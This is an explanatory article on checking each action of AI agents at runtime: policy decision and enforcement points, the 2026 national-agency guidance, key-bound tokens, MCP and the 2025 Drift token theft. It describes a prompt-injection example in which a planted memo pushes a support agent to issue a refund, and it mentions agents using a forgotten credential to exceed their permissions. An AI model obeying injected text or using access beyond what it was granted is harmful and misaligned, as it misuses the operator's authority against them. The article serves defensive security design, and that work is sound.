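# Authenticating and authorising every action of an AI agent at runtime

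## What it means to check every action

Runtime authorisation of an AI agent means deciding, each time the agent tries to act, whether it may take that particular action. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out actions with little or no step-by-step human direction. It acts through tool calls, which are structured requests to run a named function with given arguments, such as sending an email or issuing a refund. Runtime authentication means establishing, while the agent works, who or what is making each request.

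For decades, companies have controlled what software may do, and most of the mechanisms for controlling agents come from that work. A conventional service account (a login that belongs to a program) runs a stable program against resources that someone chose in advance. By contrast, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that an agent picks its tools as it goes, and that the text it has just read can affect the next pick. Nobody can therefore list and approve its actions beforehand. In May 2026, six national cyber agencies recommended checking every request, in the Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

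### One refund, step by step

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent for customer support. A customer writes that a $700 bicycle arrived damaged, and the model chooses a partial refund of $500. The shop's rules let the agent refund up to $200 on its own, require a supervisor's approval for refunds above $200 and up to $1,000, and forbid anything larger.

1. The model produces a tool call: issue a refund, order 8841, $500. So far this is only text, and no money has moved.
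2. The call reaches a policy enforcement point (PEP), the component in the path of the request that can block it. Here the PEP is a gateway, a server through which all the agent's tool calls pass. The gateway verifies the agent's credential and holds the call.
3. The PEP sends a query to the policy decision point (PDP), the component that evaluates requests against policy. The query contains the caller (the support agent, working on this customer's ticket), the action (issue a refund), the resource (order 8841) and the context (the amount, the time, any earlier refunds on the order).
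4. The PDP applies the rules and returns allow, deny or ask a person. For $500 the answer is to ask a person.
5. The PEP carries out the answer. It puts the request in front of a supervisor and forwards the call to the payment system only after she approves.
6. The system logs the request, the rule that applied, the decision and the supervisor's name.

The two terms go back at least to the IETF's *A Framework for Policy-based Admission Control* (1997), a draft from the internet's main standards body about who may reserve bandwidth on a shared network. The final version (Yavatkar, Pendarakis and Guerin, 2000) required the PEP to contact the PDP even when a request arrives with no policy information, because otherwise a sender could escape the rules by leaving fields blank. It also kept the rules themselves out of the framework. That separation lets the shop change the $200 limit at the PDP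 without touching the gateway.

The gateway is only one possible place for the PEP. Surapani and colleagues list six: a guard beside the model, the agent's own runtime, a wrapper around the tool, a gateway, an operating-system sandbox, and the service that finally performs the action. A PEP close to the model can use the conversation and the task to judge an action, but the agent may be able to reach the tool by another route. The agent can't bypass a PEP in the payment system, but a PEP there often has little to check except a credential. If the shop had also left a payment key in the agent's working environment, the gateway in this example would protect very little.

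The refund amount in the query is safe to rely on because the payment system will pay the amount given in the tool call. But the shop has to use its own login records to establish whether the customer is verified. If the model filled in a field reading "customer verified: yes", the decision would depend on the judgement of the component it is meant to control.

The log also matters because it helps an organisation trace an agent's actions back to a responsible human. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 industry survey in which only 28% of organisations could do this across all their systems.

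### Authentication and authorisation

Step 2 of the refund includes authentication, which establishes who or what is making the request, and step 4 includes authorisation, which determines whether that party may perform this action on this resource now. If authentication fails, a thief with a stolen credential can pose as the support agent and issue refunds. Without authorisation, the genuine support agent can issue a refund that nobody at the shop would have permitted.

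The second failure is easy to provoke in an agent. Suppose the customer's message about the bicycle, which may never have existed, includes a line written like an internal memo, telling the support system to refund $500 to this account and close the ticket. This is prompt injection, in which an attacker places instructions in material the model reads and the model follows them.

Authentication cannot detect prompt injection, because the request reaching the gateway still comes from the real agent, with its own valid credential, over the usual connection. Stronger proof of identity would only confirm that the real agent sent it. The refund rule does not detect the injection either, but the $500 refund exceeds the $200 limit, so the rule holds the payment for a supervisor regardless of how the memo affected the model's output.

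One could instead train the model to ignore injected instructions. Surapani and colleagues say such training does reduce how often models obey injected text, and they consider it a useful first filter. But they object that an attacker can retry. If a model falls for 2% of independent attempts, an attacker who sends fifty tickets has roughly a 64% chance of at least one success. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) doubts that the problem will go away. Its December 2025 post, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, traces the problem to a technology that does not inherently distinguish instructions from data. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the post's author as thinking it "very possible" that no complete fix will ever arrive.

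The NCSC prefers to describe the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a trusted program that is tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. The phrase comes from a story that Norm Hardy called "nearly true" in *The Confused Deputy* (1988). Tymshare sold time on shared computers, and its customers used a compiler that had permission to write files in a system directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output. One customer named the company's billing file, which was in that directory, and the compiler overwrote it.

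Hardy's story shows that checking every action may not be enough. The operating system checked the write and allowed it because the compiler had permission, but the check did not cover whose request the compiler was carrying out. A refund check that tests only whether the support agent may issue refunds has the same flaw. The query in step 3 therefore includes the customer's ticket as well as the agent, so that a rule can require that the order belong to the customer who opened the ticket.

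Even with limits, an injected request for $150 passes, and so do ten of them on ten tickets if the PDP judges each request in isolation. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US standards institute NIST, calls this singular evaluation and contrasts it with contextual evaluation, which takes the caller's recent history into account. Its example is a personnel clerk who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day and suddenly opens more than 100. Singular evaluation can be faster, but it can miss an attacker who stays within the clerk's allowed role. Contextual evaluation is more likely to catch the pattern, but it requires keeping state on every caller.

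### Start-up, token issue, or each action

The shop could check the agent's authority at different moments, and the choice matters most when something changes during the day. Say the agent starts at 9:00. At 9:05 an identity service issues it a token that is valid for eight hours. The agent will present this token with its requests as evidence of what it may do. At 11:00 a manager notices a run of fraudulent claims and cuts the agent's limit from $200 to $50. At 11:10 the agent requests a refund of $150.

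If the system checks permissions only at start-up, the money goes out, because the system is still relying on what it looked up at 9:00. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that an attacker can exploit such a stale "allow" decision, and gives a hypothetical example involving a similar support agent. An organisation gives a third-party scheduling component broad access at start-up. An attacker takes over the component, the agent keeps relying on cached decisions, and the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds.

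A check made when the token is issued is more recent, by five minutes in this case, but the payment still goes through. Tokens also tend to be coarse. In OAuth, the standard that most web services use for delegated access, a token lists scopes such as `email.send`, and Surapani and colleagues observe that such a scope doesn't specify the recipient or the task. A token can also outlast the task. For example, the agent may close its last ticket at noon and hold a working token until five. Shorter token lifetimes help, as do newer OAuth extensions that write the details of a particular transaction into the token. A shop that checked the amount of each refund before issuing a fresh token for it would be very close to checking each action.

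When every action is checked, the PEP queries the PDP at 11:10, the PDP applies the $50 limit, and the request goes to a supervisor. This follows the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder's *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) defines as checking every access to every object for authority. The paper draws two consequences that still apply. First, the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, so authorising each action also requires authentication. Second, designers should be sceptical of proposals to gain speed by remembering the result of an earlier check, because every remembered result must then be updated when authority changes. The paper also notes that withdrawing someone's access in the middle of a job may severely disrupt the work.

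Zero trust, as Rose and colleagues describe it for NIST, is the best-known modern relative of complete mediation. It assumes the network is already compromised and doesn't trust a request just because it comes from inside. They compare the older approach to an airport where passengers pass one security checkpoint and then move freely around the boarding area, where everyone is trusted. Zero trust moves the checkpoint as close as possible to each gate, to shrink the area in which trust is assumed.

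Zero trust, as NIST defines it, doesn't quite require checking every action. The definition refers to "per-request access decisions", but one of the basic tenets grants access per session and allows trust to have been evaluated only "sometime recently", not directly before the transaction. Another leaves it to policy when to repeat the checks during a session, balancing security against availability, usability and cost. A shop could follow those tenets and still pay out the $150 at 11:10.

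### What "central" can mean

People who recommend a central policy decision point can have quite different systems in mind. Three meanings are in circulation.

Central authorship means that the shop writes its rules in one place, under one owner. It does not determine where the rules are evaluated. For example, each application might build them in at its next release and evaluate them itself.

With a central service, every PEP in the company sends all its queries to the same PDP. The service may run on many machines, but they all use the same rules and data, so they give the same answer.

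With central rules and local evaluators, the shop writes the rules in one place and keeps sending copies to small PDPs, one beside each gateway. Each PDP can then decide without a network call.

| | What decides the refund | When a lower limit takes effect | If the link to the centre breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central authorship | Whatever evaluator each application contains | When each application next takes up the rules | Applications carry on with the rules they have |
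| Central service | The shared PDP | At the next query | No decisions until the link returns |
| Central rules, local evaluators | A PDP beside the gateway | When the new copy arrives | Local PDPs carry on with their last copy |

The choice of where to evaluate policy is as old as the terms PDP and PEP. Yavatkar and colleagues described three arrangements: a remote policy server that serves many network devices, a PDP in the same device as the PEP, and a mixture in which a local PDP gives a partial answer and a remote PDP makes the final decision. They thought a central server suited policies of wide scope, and a local one suited policies that depend on fast-changing local conditions. They also advised against making every device contact a remote PDP, since a request that crosses many devices would be delayed at each. An agent that makes forty tool calls to finish one task would similarly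 be delayed at each call if every check went to a remote PDP.

Local evaluation works less well for rules that depend on shared data. In the refund example, each local PDP can enforce a limit of $200 per refund on its own, but a limit of $2,000 in refunds per day across all agents depends on a running total that every gateway adds to. The PDPs must either share that total constantly, which brings back much of the network traffic that local evaluation was meant to avoid, or work from a total that is slightly out of date.

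### When the check cannot be completed

If the PDP crashes or the network drops the query, the PEP receives no decision on the tool call. A system that then blocks the call fails closed, and one that allows it fails open.

Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults supports failing closed. They argued that a system should refuse access unless there is a positive reason to grant it, partly because people quickly report being wrongly refused, while wrongly granted access may go unnoticed for years. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's guidance likewise recommends that agents stop in uncertain situations and refer the matter to a human reviewer.

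Checking every action can reduce availability. Rose and colleagues note that decision and enforcement components become key parts of every business process, so work suffers whenever they are slow or unreachable. If the shop's system fails closed, customers with genuine claims wait until the PDP recovers. Failing open would let an attacker who can disable the PDP bypass the refund limit too. The shop could reasonably choose a different rule for each action, letting the agent look up delivery dates during an outage while holding every refund.

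Local policy decision points (PDPs) make the dilemma rarer but do not remove it. When the link is down, a local PDP still returns decisions, so the gateway shows no sign of failure. If the manager revokes the agent's refund rights during the outage, the gateway keeps approving refunds under the old rules until the updated copy arrives.

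## The 2026 guidance from six national cyber agencies

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* with the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US National Security Agency, and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Canada and New Zealand. They published it on 1 May 2026 for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and companies that build or run agents. Most of the document covers other matters, such as testing, logging and vetting third-party components. Its advice on runtime checks is mainly in one sentence and part of a list.

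The guidance is not legally binding. CISA (2026) described its contents as recommendations and urged readers to "read and implement" them. In a disclaimer, the agencies describe the material as general, warn readers not to treat it as legal advice, and accept no liability for losses from relying on it. A regulator or a large customer could still make a recommendation binding by copying it into a rule or a contract.

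### What the agencies recommend

The sentence comes in a passage on governance. Autonomous actions, the agencies write, require "continuous runtime authentication with centralised policy decision points for each action". Oddly, the three practices listed underneath have nothing to do with runtime checks. They are to maintain governance policies, to define who is legally accountable, and to train staff. The practical version appears four pages later, in a list on privileges and authentication, which includes these measures:

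- The agent gives a fresh cryptographic proof of its identity before every privileged call, so that a login from this morning isn't enough.
- For high-impact or privileged actions, the system issues a credential only when the agent needs it.
- Whoever sends an authorised command signs it, and the system checks that nobody has altered the agent's task or constraints.
- The agent performs attestation, which means proving that it is running the expected, unmodified code.
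- A central PDP verifies identity and authorisation for each request.

These measures depend on an earlier recommendation in the document that developers give every agent its own identity and keys. The organisation then keeps a registry of agents and refuses any agent or key that isn't in it. If five agents shared one key, the organisation could not tell from a fresh proof which of them had made a call.

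Attestation and signatures are no better than other forms of authentication at detecting prompt injection. An agent that follows injected instructions is still running the expected code, and its signature on the resulting request is valid.

### The procurement agent

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners illustrate the risks with short hypothetical scenarios. In two of them, the outcome depends on when the organisation checked an agent's permissions.

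In one scenario, an organisation lets an agent approve purchases and correspond with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent broad access to financial systems, email and contract files, and checks those permissions only at deployment. Other agents gradually come to trust this agent's output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and uses the agent's privileges to alter contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because every action carries the trusted agent's identity.

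A check on each payment would have stopped this if the rule had required something the attacker couldn't supply, such as a matching purchase order in a system the agent couldn't edit, or a manager's approval above a certain sum. But if the policy simply lets the procurement agent approve payments, the PDP will allow every one, because the organisation's original mistake was to grant the agent too much authority and repeating the check doesn't reduce it.

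The value of fresh proof depends on how the attacker uses the compromised tool. If the tool has copied the agent's access token and calls the payment system directly, a demand for fresh proof would stop it, provided the tool can't reach the agent's secret key. But the agencies describe an attacker who exploits the agent through carefully crafted requests, and they call this a confused deputy. If the agent itself makes the payment call, it uses its own key and the proof succeeds.

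Checking the procurement agent's calls also does little to protect the other agents that trust it. If one of them files an altered contract as genuine, its request may be entirely valid, and a PDP would need some independent record to detect that the contract's contents are false.

### The support agent

The scenario of the hijacked scheduling component makes a better case for fresh checks, because there the agencies directly blame cached decisions. The agent is meant to sort support tickets and retrieve account information. After an attacker takes over the component, the agent can also call sensitive account-management functions, and those calls succeed because an "allow" decision was cached at start-up.

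A fresh query could help when the component calls an account-management function. As with the lowered refund limit, the query returns a different answer if something relevant has changed since start-up, for example if security staff have noticed the takeover and withdrawn the component's access. If nobody has noticed, the PDP may consult the same broad grant, which the organisation made without a thorough review, and allow the call. If a rule required an open ticket from the account's owner, the PDP could still refuse the call, because it would be checking the particular request.

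When the attacker moves to the billing and refund agents, an enforcement point in front of the billing tools could refuse requests from the support agent. But the enforcement point would not help if the two agents' environments were so poorly separated that the attacker could take the billing agent's key and pose as that agent. The agencies also recommend isolating agents from one another, which might matter more than the PDP in this scenario.

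### "Each request" and "every privileged call"

The agencies attach their controls to different sets of calls:

| Control | When the agencies recommend it |
|---|---|
| Mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity | All calls between agents, and from agents to services |
| Decision by a central PDP | "Each action" in the governance passage, "each request" in the list |
| Fresh cryptographic proof | "Every privileged call" |
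| Just-in-time credential | High-impact or privileged actions |
| Human approval | High-impact actions |

An agent might make forty tool calls to settle one claim, thirty-nine to look things up and one to pay a refund. If only the refund counts as privileged, the agent queries the policy decision point (PDP) forty times and gives fresh proof once. That is a sensible division of effort, and probably what the agencies intended.

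However, the recommendation about each request covers identity as well as authorisation. The two are compatible if the enforcement point verifies the agent's existing token on ordinary calls and demands new proof only on privileged ones. The agencies don't say this, and a strict reader could conclude that all forty calls need new proof. The difference matters if someone steals a bearer token, a credential that works for anyone who holds it. Under the lenient reading, the thief can't pay a refund but may be able to make the other thirty-nine calls, some of which return customers' addresses.

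The agencies also do not define "privileged", so an organisation has to decide which calls qualify. It would be unwise to let the agent label its own calls, since injected text could affect the label. The agencies leave it to designers or operators, not the agent, to decide when human approval applies. The same principle would work for fresh proofs.

The guidance doesn't define "action" either, although another of its scenarios shows why it should. A malicious insider asks an update agent to install a security patch on every machine and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both because its permissions allow it. If the agent uses one tool to install patches and another to delete files, the PDP receives separate requests and can refuse the deletion. If the agent instead writes a single script to do both and passes it to a tool that runs scripts, the PDP receives one request and would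 have to analyse the script or rely on the file system to check the deletion.

### What the advice leaves open

The agencies set no limit on how long a PDP may take to reach a decision. If an agent makes forty calls in a row, a PDP that takes 20 milliseconds per decision adds less than a second to the task, while one that takes two seconds adds 80 seconds. An organisation could read "each request" as applying in both cases, but might tolerate only the shorter delay.

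The agencies also give no rule for what to do when the PDP is unreachable. Their advice that agents stop and escalate in uncertain situations suggests blocking the call, but they also recommend graceful degradation, in which an agent keeps some functions when others fail. An organisation can follow both recommendations by deciding in advance which functions may continue without a decision from the PDP, but the agencies don't say how to choose them.

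The agencies also do not say whether "centralised" means a central service or central rules applied by local evaluators. Their warning about stale "allow" decisions favours a central service, but their warning about single points of failure favours local evaluators.

The agencies report no trial of these controls and no estimate of how many attacks the controls would prevent. They acknowledge that gaps in current evaluation methods can make reliable validation of agent security "nearly impossible".

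The agencies' best defence is that they never meant organisations to rely on the PDP alone. They ask for fail-safe defaults and overlapping controls, so that no single mechanism is decisive. They also tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and to consider whether a repetitive process could simply be reduced or abolished. If an agent only sorts tickets, an organisation can block all its calls during an hour-long PDP outage with little disruption.

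This reply works better for wrong decisions than for missing ones. If the PDP wrongly allows a payment, a human approval step may still catch it. If the PDP is down, extra approval doesn't supply the missing decision unless the organisation has arranged for a person to take over. The low-risk limit is also hard to reconcile with parts of the document, which opens with agents in critical infrastructure and defence and gives detailed advice on high-impact actions. The guidance is a reasonable list of things to think about, but an engineer building a system from it would have to make most of the hard choices alone.

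### NIST's work on agent identity

NIST had begun work on these choices three months earlier. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) invited comments on a possible project at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), a part of NIST that builds example systems from commercial products. They treat several matters as open on which the six agencies give brief recommendations. For example, they ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, how an agent can prove its authority to perform a specific action, and how to set least privilege when nobody can fully predict which actions an agent will need. This unpredictability is a serious difficulty for any central PDP, because someone has to write its rules before the agent chooses what to do.

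The project would initially cover agents inside an enterprise, but not external agents from untrusted sources. One proposed use is an agent that analyses security information and may act on it, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge carries elevated risk. The plan to demonstrate such a use suggests that the six agencies' limit to low-risk, non-sensitive tasks is not the settled official view.

In *Back to the Future*, a NIST blog post from August 2026, Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo draw on the public comments and argue that many of the problems are decades old. People give agents their own passwords, or long-lived keys that work for anyone who finds them, and standards to fix much of this already exist. Two newer specifications are relevant to central decisions. AuthZEN provides a common interface for communicating with an external PDP, so an organisation doesn't have to invent its own. Transaction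 Tokens are meant to carry information about authority along a chain of people and agents, and to help ensure that authority narrows with each delegation. They could give a PDP evidence of whose authority lay behind a request, which it lacked in the procurement scenario.

Fisher and Galluzzo are more wary of human approval than the six agencies are. People who are asked too often learn to click "allow" without thinking, just as someone sent repeated login prompts by an attacker may eventually approve one. A PDP that often refers requests to a person could therefore make human approval less reliable. NIST also warns that an agent with strictly limited permissions may find a forgotten credential and use it to gain more. If that credential lets the agent bypass the enforcement point, the PDP never receives the request.

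Official work on credentials has moved faster than work on agents' authority. On 15 September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026) reports in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* that the guidelines recommend how government agencies and cloud providers should issue, verify and revoke tokens. These tokens are of limited use to a central PDP unless it can also tell which agent is calling. The US government has no unified system across its agencies for identifying AI agents, according to remarks by the intelligence official Doug Cossa in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026).

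NIST continued its series on agent identity in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026). *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), a conference session on 10 November, reported over 600 formal responses to the concept paper and described the demonstration project as still planned. In mid-November, NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it now uses "SI", for super intelligence, in place of "AI"), offered a summary of the comments and invited more on a rolling basis. NIST had yet to publish the draft project description or its intended final product, a practice guide with example systems built in its laboratories.

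## The 2025 Drift token theft and proof of identity on each request

A theft in August 2025 shows the risk of accepting a token without proof of who is sending it. Drift is an AI chat agent that companies put on their websites to talk to visitors and collect sales leads. Its owner, Salesloft, lets customers connect it to other systems, including Salesforce, where many companies keep sales records and support correspondence. To connect Drift, a customer authorises an OAuth token, which Drift presents whenever it needs the customer's records.

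Google's report on the incident, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), found that thieves had used such tokens to export large volumes of Salesforce data from as early as 8 August until at least 18 August. The thieves then searched the data for passwords and cloud access keys. Larsen told CyberScoop that Google knew of "over 700 potentially impacted organizations" (*Hundreds of Salesforce customers impacted by attack spree*), while Salesforce's *Security Advisory* (2025) refers to "a small number of customers". Both accounts may be right, because Google was counting organisations that might have lost data, and 700 is a small share of Salesforce's customers.

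The break-in had begun months earlier. According to Salesloft's *Trust Center*, the thieves had access to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing code, from March to June 2025. They then entered Drift's environment on Amazon Web Services (AWS) and took the tokens for customers' integrations. Mandiant, Google's incident response firm, reported that the thieves also took code and the secrets in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads as it runs. In September 2025, CyberScoop pointed out that Salesloft had not explained how the thieves got into AWS, or why it stored the tokens there. Mandiant's closing summary doesn't explain how they got into AWS either.

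The thieves held bearer tokens, so Salesforce treated them as an authorised client. They did not need to trick Drift's model or find a flaw in Salesforce. Checking the same token again on every request would not have stopped them, because it was valid every time.

Cloudflare (2025), a network and security company that lost support correspondence in the theft, published a timeline of the intrusion into its Salesforce account. The thief first logged in on 12 August and spent several days counting records and studying how the support system worked. On 17 August they logged in at 11:11:23, exported the text of the support cases in just over three minutes, and deleted the export job at 11:15:42. Cloudflare first heard of the problem on 23 August. It later found 104 of its own API tokens in the stolen text, because customers had pasted them into support requests.

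Drift also stored credentials for services other than Salesforce. Larsen and colleagues found that the thieves had used tokens for Drift's email integration on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised.

### Exchanging a broad token for a narrow one

One way to reduce the damage from a stolen token is to make the token good for very little. RFC 8693, the internet standard for token exchange, lets a program hand one token to an authorisation server and ask for a narrower one. Suppose Dana, an employee at the online shop, sets the support agent to work on the morning's tickets. When the agent needs to refund an order, the exchange could go like this:

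1. The agent sends the authorisation server Dana's token, as evidence of whose authority it is using, and its own token, as evidence of who is acting.
2. It names the service it wants to call (the payment system) and the scope it needs (refunds).
3. The server verifies both tokens and checks whether its policy lets this agent act for Dana there.
4. It returns a token addressed to the payment system, with only the refund scope and a life of, say, five minutes.

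The new token names Dana as its subject and the agent in a field called `act`, short for actor. If the agent passes the job to a second agent, the second agent's name goes in `act` and the first agent's name moves to a nested field inside it. The payment system can then log the whole chain. But under RFC 8693, the nested names are for information only, and services are to base access decisions on the subject and the current actor. A shop would have to go beyond the standard to refuse a refund because an unvetted agent had handled the job earlier.

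The narrowing isn't automatic either. Silverlock observes in *The Agent Access Model* that the authorisation server's policy determines what the server issues. With a careless policy, the server could return a token as broad as the one it received.

A narrow token is still a bearer token unless the server ties it to a key. The agent also has to store a credential that it exchanges for narrow tokens, and a thief who copies that credential can keep requesting them.

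### Tokens that need a key

A thief who steals a key-bound token also needs a secret key to use it. The most common design for ordinary web requests is DPoP (Demonstrating Proof of Possession), set out in RFC 9449. The agent generates a pair of keys, one secret and one public, and proves that it holds the secret key when it asks for a token. The authorisation server writes a fingerprint of the public key into the token. The agent then sends each request with the token and a new proof, a short message signed with the secret key.

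A proof contains these fields:

| Field | Content | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| `typ` | The fixed value `dpop+jwt` | Stops someone from passing off another kind of signed message as a proof |
| `alg` | The signature algorithm | Tells the server how to verify the signature |
| `jwk` | The agent's public key | Lets the server verify the signature and compare the key with the token |
| `jti` | A unique identifier | Lets the server recognise a proof it has already seen |
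| `htm` | The HTTP method, such as GET or POST | Ties the proof to one kind of request |
| `htu` | The web address, without its query string | Ties the proof to one destination |
| `iat` | The time of creation | Lets the server refuse old proofs |
| `ath` | A hash of the access token | Ties the proof to one token |
| `nonce` | A value the server supplied, if it did so | Shows that the agent made the proof after receiving that value |

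The server then makes the following checks, in the order in which RFC 9449 lists them:

1. The request carries exactly one proof, in the correct format, with all the required fields.
2. The type is right, and the algorithm is a public-key signature that the server accepts.
3. The signature matches the public key in the proof, and the agent hasn't included its secret key by mistake.
4. The method matches the request.
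5. The address matches the request, ignoring any query string.
6. The nonce matches, if the server supplied one.
7. The proof is recent enough.
8. The hash matches the access token, and the key in the proof matches the fingerprint in the token.

The last check stops a thief who has only the token. The thief can generate a new key pair and sign a valid proof with it, but the new public key will not match the fingerprint in the token.

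Someone who copies a whole request, including its proof, could still resend it within the few seconds or minutes that the server allows. To prevent this, the server can store each `jti` until the proof expires, although RFC 9449 leaves that optional. Nonces protect against a different attack, in which an intruder who briefly controls the agent's machine signs proofs dated in the future and uses them after losing access. They add a round trip whenever the server rejects a request and supplies a new nonce. Signing and verification usually take well under a millisecond.

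Mutual TLS ties the token to a key at the connection level. In ordinary TLS, which encrypts most web traffic, only the server presents a certificate. In mutual TLS, the agent also presents one and proves during the opening handshake that it holds the matching secret key. It does this once per connection, even if it then makes forty calls. Under RFC 8705, the authorisation server can put a fingerprint of the agent's certificate in the token, and the payment system compares that fingerprint with the certificate the agent presented.

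The guidance from the six agencies recommends mutual TLS on all calls between agents and services, with a fresh proof for privileged calls. An organisation could do both by running DPoP over a mutual TLS connection. But many companies end the encrypted connection at a gateway, so the payment system behind it has to rely on the gateway to report which certificate the agent presented. With DPoP, the gateway can forward the proof itself, which the payment system can verify if it has the address to which the agent originally sent the request.

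### Where the key comes from

A key-bound token is only as safe as its key. If the shop generates the key by hand and saves it in a settings file, an attacker can steal the key as well as the token.

Workload identity removes the need to keep a password in a settings file. The system running a program confirms the program's identity, based on what it is and where it runs. With SPIFFE, an open standard for this, a small identity service on each machine uses the operating system or cloud platform to identify the process making a request. If the process matches a registered workload, the service issues a certificate that lasts for perhaps an hour and renews it automatically. The agent starts with no stored password, so there is none to steal from its code or environment variables.

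The certificate identifies a workload, which may include more than one agent. If fifty agents serving fifty customers run in one process, they and any malicious code that enters the process may all get the same identity.

Attestation adds evidence about the software. A protected chip or a cloud platform records a hash of the code as it loads and signs the result, and a verifier compares the hash with a list of approved versions. The identity service can then withhold a key from any program that isn't on the list. But somebody has to update the list with every release, or the agent will lose its credentials after a routine upgrade.

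The hash stays the same when an injected memo deceives the model. The shop's attestation covers the program that sends the prompts and carries out the tool calls, so if the model runs at an outside provider, the attestation may not establish which model is answering.

### One address for many tools

DPoP works best when different actions have different web addresses. Agents increasingly reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for requests between agents and tool servers, but MCP does not separate actions by address. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools created in public MCP repositories between November 2024 and February 2026.

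The 28 July 2026 revision of Model Context Protocol's *Streamable HTTP* (2026) specifies that an MCP server has a single address for all its tools and that the client sends every call there as a POST request. A DPoP proof for looking up an order would therefore contain the same method and address as a proof for refunding one. Suppose a compromised gateway decrypts the agent's traffic, replaces a lookup with a $150 refund, and forwards it with the original token and proof. The proof would pass all eight checks. Having the server record each `jti` wouldn't help, since it has not received this proof before.

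Silverlock also notes that a DPoP proof does not cover the request body, query parameters or tool arguments. He concludes that the software handling the agent's tool calls must finalise the complete request before authorising it, and then execute exactly that request. This protects the call until it leaves that software, but a gateway further along could still change it.

MCP's core rules do not require DPoP. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, but a client that uses it over HTTP must send a bearer token with every request, and the server must check that the issuer intended the token for that server. This prevents a malicious tool server from taking a token it receives and using it elsewhere. It would not have stopped the Drift thieves, because they used Salesforce tokens at Salesforce. The specification's list of standards does not include DPoP,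 mutual TLS or token exchange, though optional extensions can add other mechanisms.

Another MCP rule tends to broaden tokens as a job goes on. If a token lacks a scope that a call needs, the server's response lists the missing scope, and the client should request a new token with that scope and all those it requested before. This keeps the agent from losing a permission it will need again, but it also means that someone who steals the current token late in a long job could do almost everything the agent has done so far.

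The July revision does make it easier for a gateway to identify the tool being called. Each tool call must now carry the tool's name in an `Mcp-Name` header, and a server can ask clients to copy chosen arguments into other headers. Numbers in these headers must be whole, so a shop that wanted to include the refund amount would have to give it in cents. According to the release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), gateways can route and authorise requests directly on the new headers.

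A gateway that authorises requests from their headers alone relies on the server behind it to check that the header matches the body. If an attacker writes "look up order" in the header and "issue refund" in the body, the gateway approves a lookup. The specification requires any server that processes the body to reject such a mismatch, but a server that skips this check would issue the refund. A compromised gateway could also change the header and the body together, because DPoP doesn't cover these headers.

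A request signature can cover both the tool an agent calls and the amount it pays. Under RFC 9421, the agent chooses which parts of the request to sign, such as the method, the address, any header and a hash of the body. The payment system verifies the signature and then computes the hash of the body itself. If a gateway has changed the tool or raised the amount from $50 to $150, this hash won't match the signed one.

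The payment system must specify which parts of each request the agent signs, because a valid signature over only the date would not protect the rest of the request. It also needs a time limit on signatures and a record of recent ones to stop replays. If a gateway edits a request, for instance to remove personal data, it breaks the agent's signature and must sign the new version with its own key. The payment system then has to trust the gateway again.

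Signing the content solves only part of the problem, because the signature shows just that the holder of the agent's key sent these arguments. The research system aiAuthZ also signs a person's messages, to tie each tool call to someone who asked for it.

AAuth, a draft protocol for agents, would combine several of these functions. According to Silverlock, draft 09 gives each running instance of an agent its own identity and covers tool permissions, auditing, and authorisation that arrives after the request. The draft is still changing, and an agent can use it only with services that support it.

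### How long a revoked token keeps working

An agent that proves its identity may no longer have permission to act. If the shop revokes an agent's access, the way services check its tokens determines how long it can keep acting.

A service can check a signed token without contacting the issuer. It verifies the issuer's signature with a public key it already has and reads the expiry time. This is fast, and it works when the issuer is down. But suppose an agent receives a 60-minute token at 11:00 and a manager revokes its access at 11:01. A payment system that checks tokens this way will still accept the token until noon, 59 minutes later.

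The shop could issue 5-minute tokens instead, or have the payment system check each token with the issuer as it arrives. The table shows the load for 1,000 agents that each make ten calls a minute.

| Method | Longest a revoked token works | Requests to the identity service per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute token, checked offline | 60 minutes | 1,000 |
| 5-minute token, checked offline | 5 minutes | 12,000 |
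| 60-minute token, live lookup on every call | Until the next call | 601,000 |
| 60-minute token, lookup result kept for 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 121,000 |

Twelve thousand requests an hour is only three or four a second, so the 5-minute token is worth using for most organisations. Live lookups come to about 167 a second and add a network trip to every call. With live lookups, all work also stops as soon as the identity service fails, unless the payment system fails open. Agents with 5-minute tokens can keep working through a very short outage.

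The shorter-lived token helps only if the issuer refuses to renew it. Many OAuth clients also hold a refresh token, a longer-lived credential used to obtain new access tokens, and the manager has to revoke that too.

Continuous access evaluation aims to revoke access promptly without constant lookups. When something important changes, the identity service sends a signed message to the services that rely on it. The OpenID Foundation's Continuous Access Evaluation Profile defines standard messages for events such as an administrator ending a session, a credential changing, or an account's risk level rising. After receiving such a message, the payment system can reject the agent's token even though its signature is valid and it has 50 minutes left before it expires.

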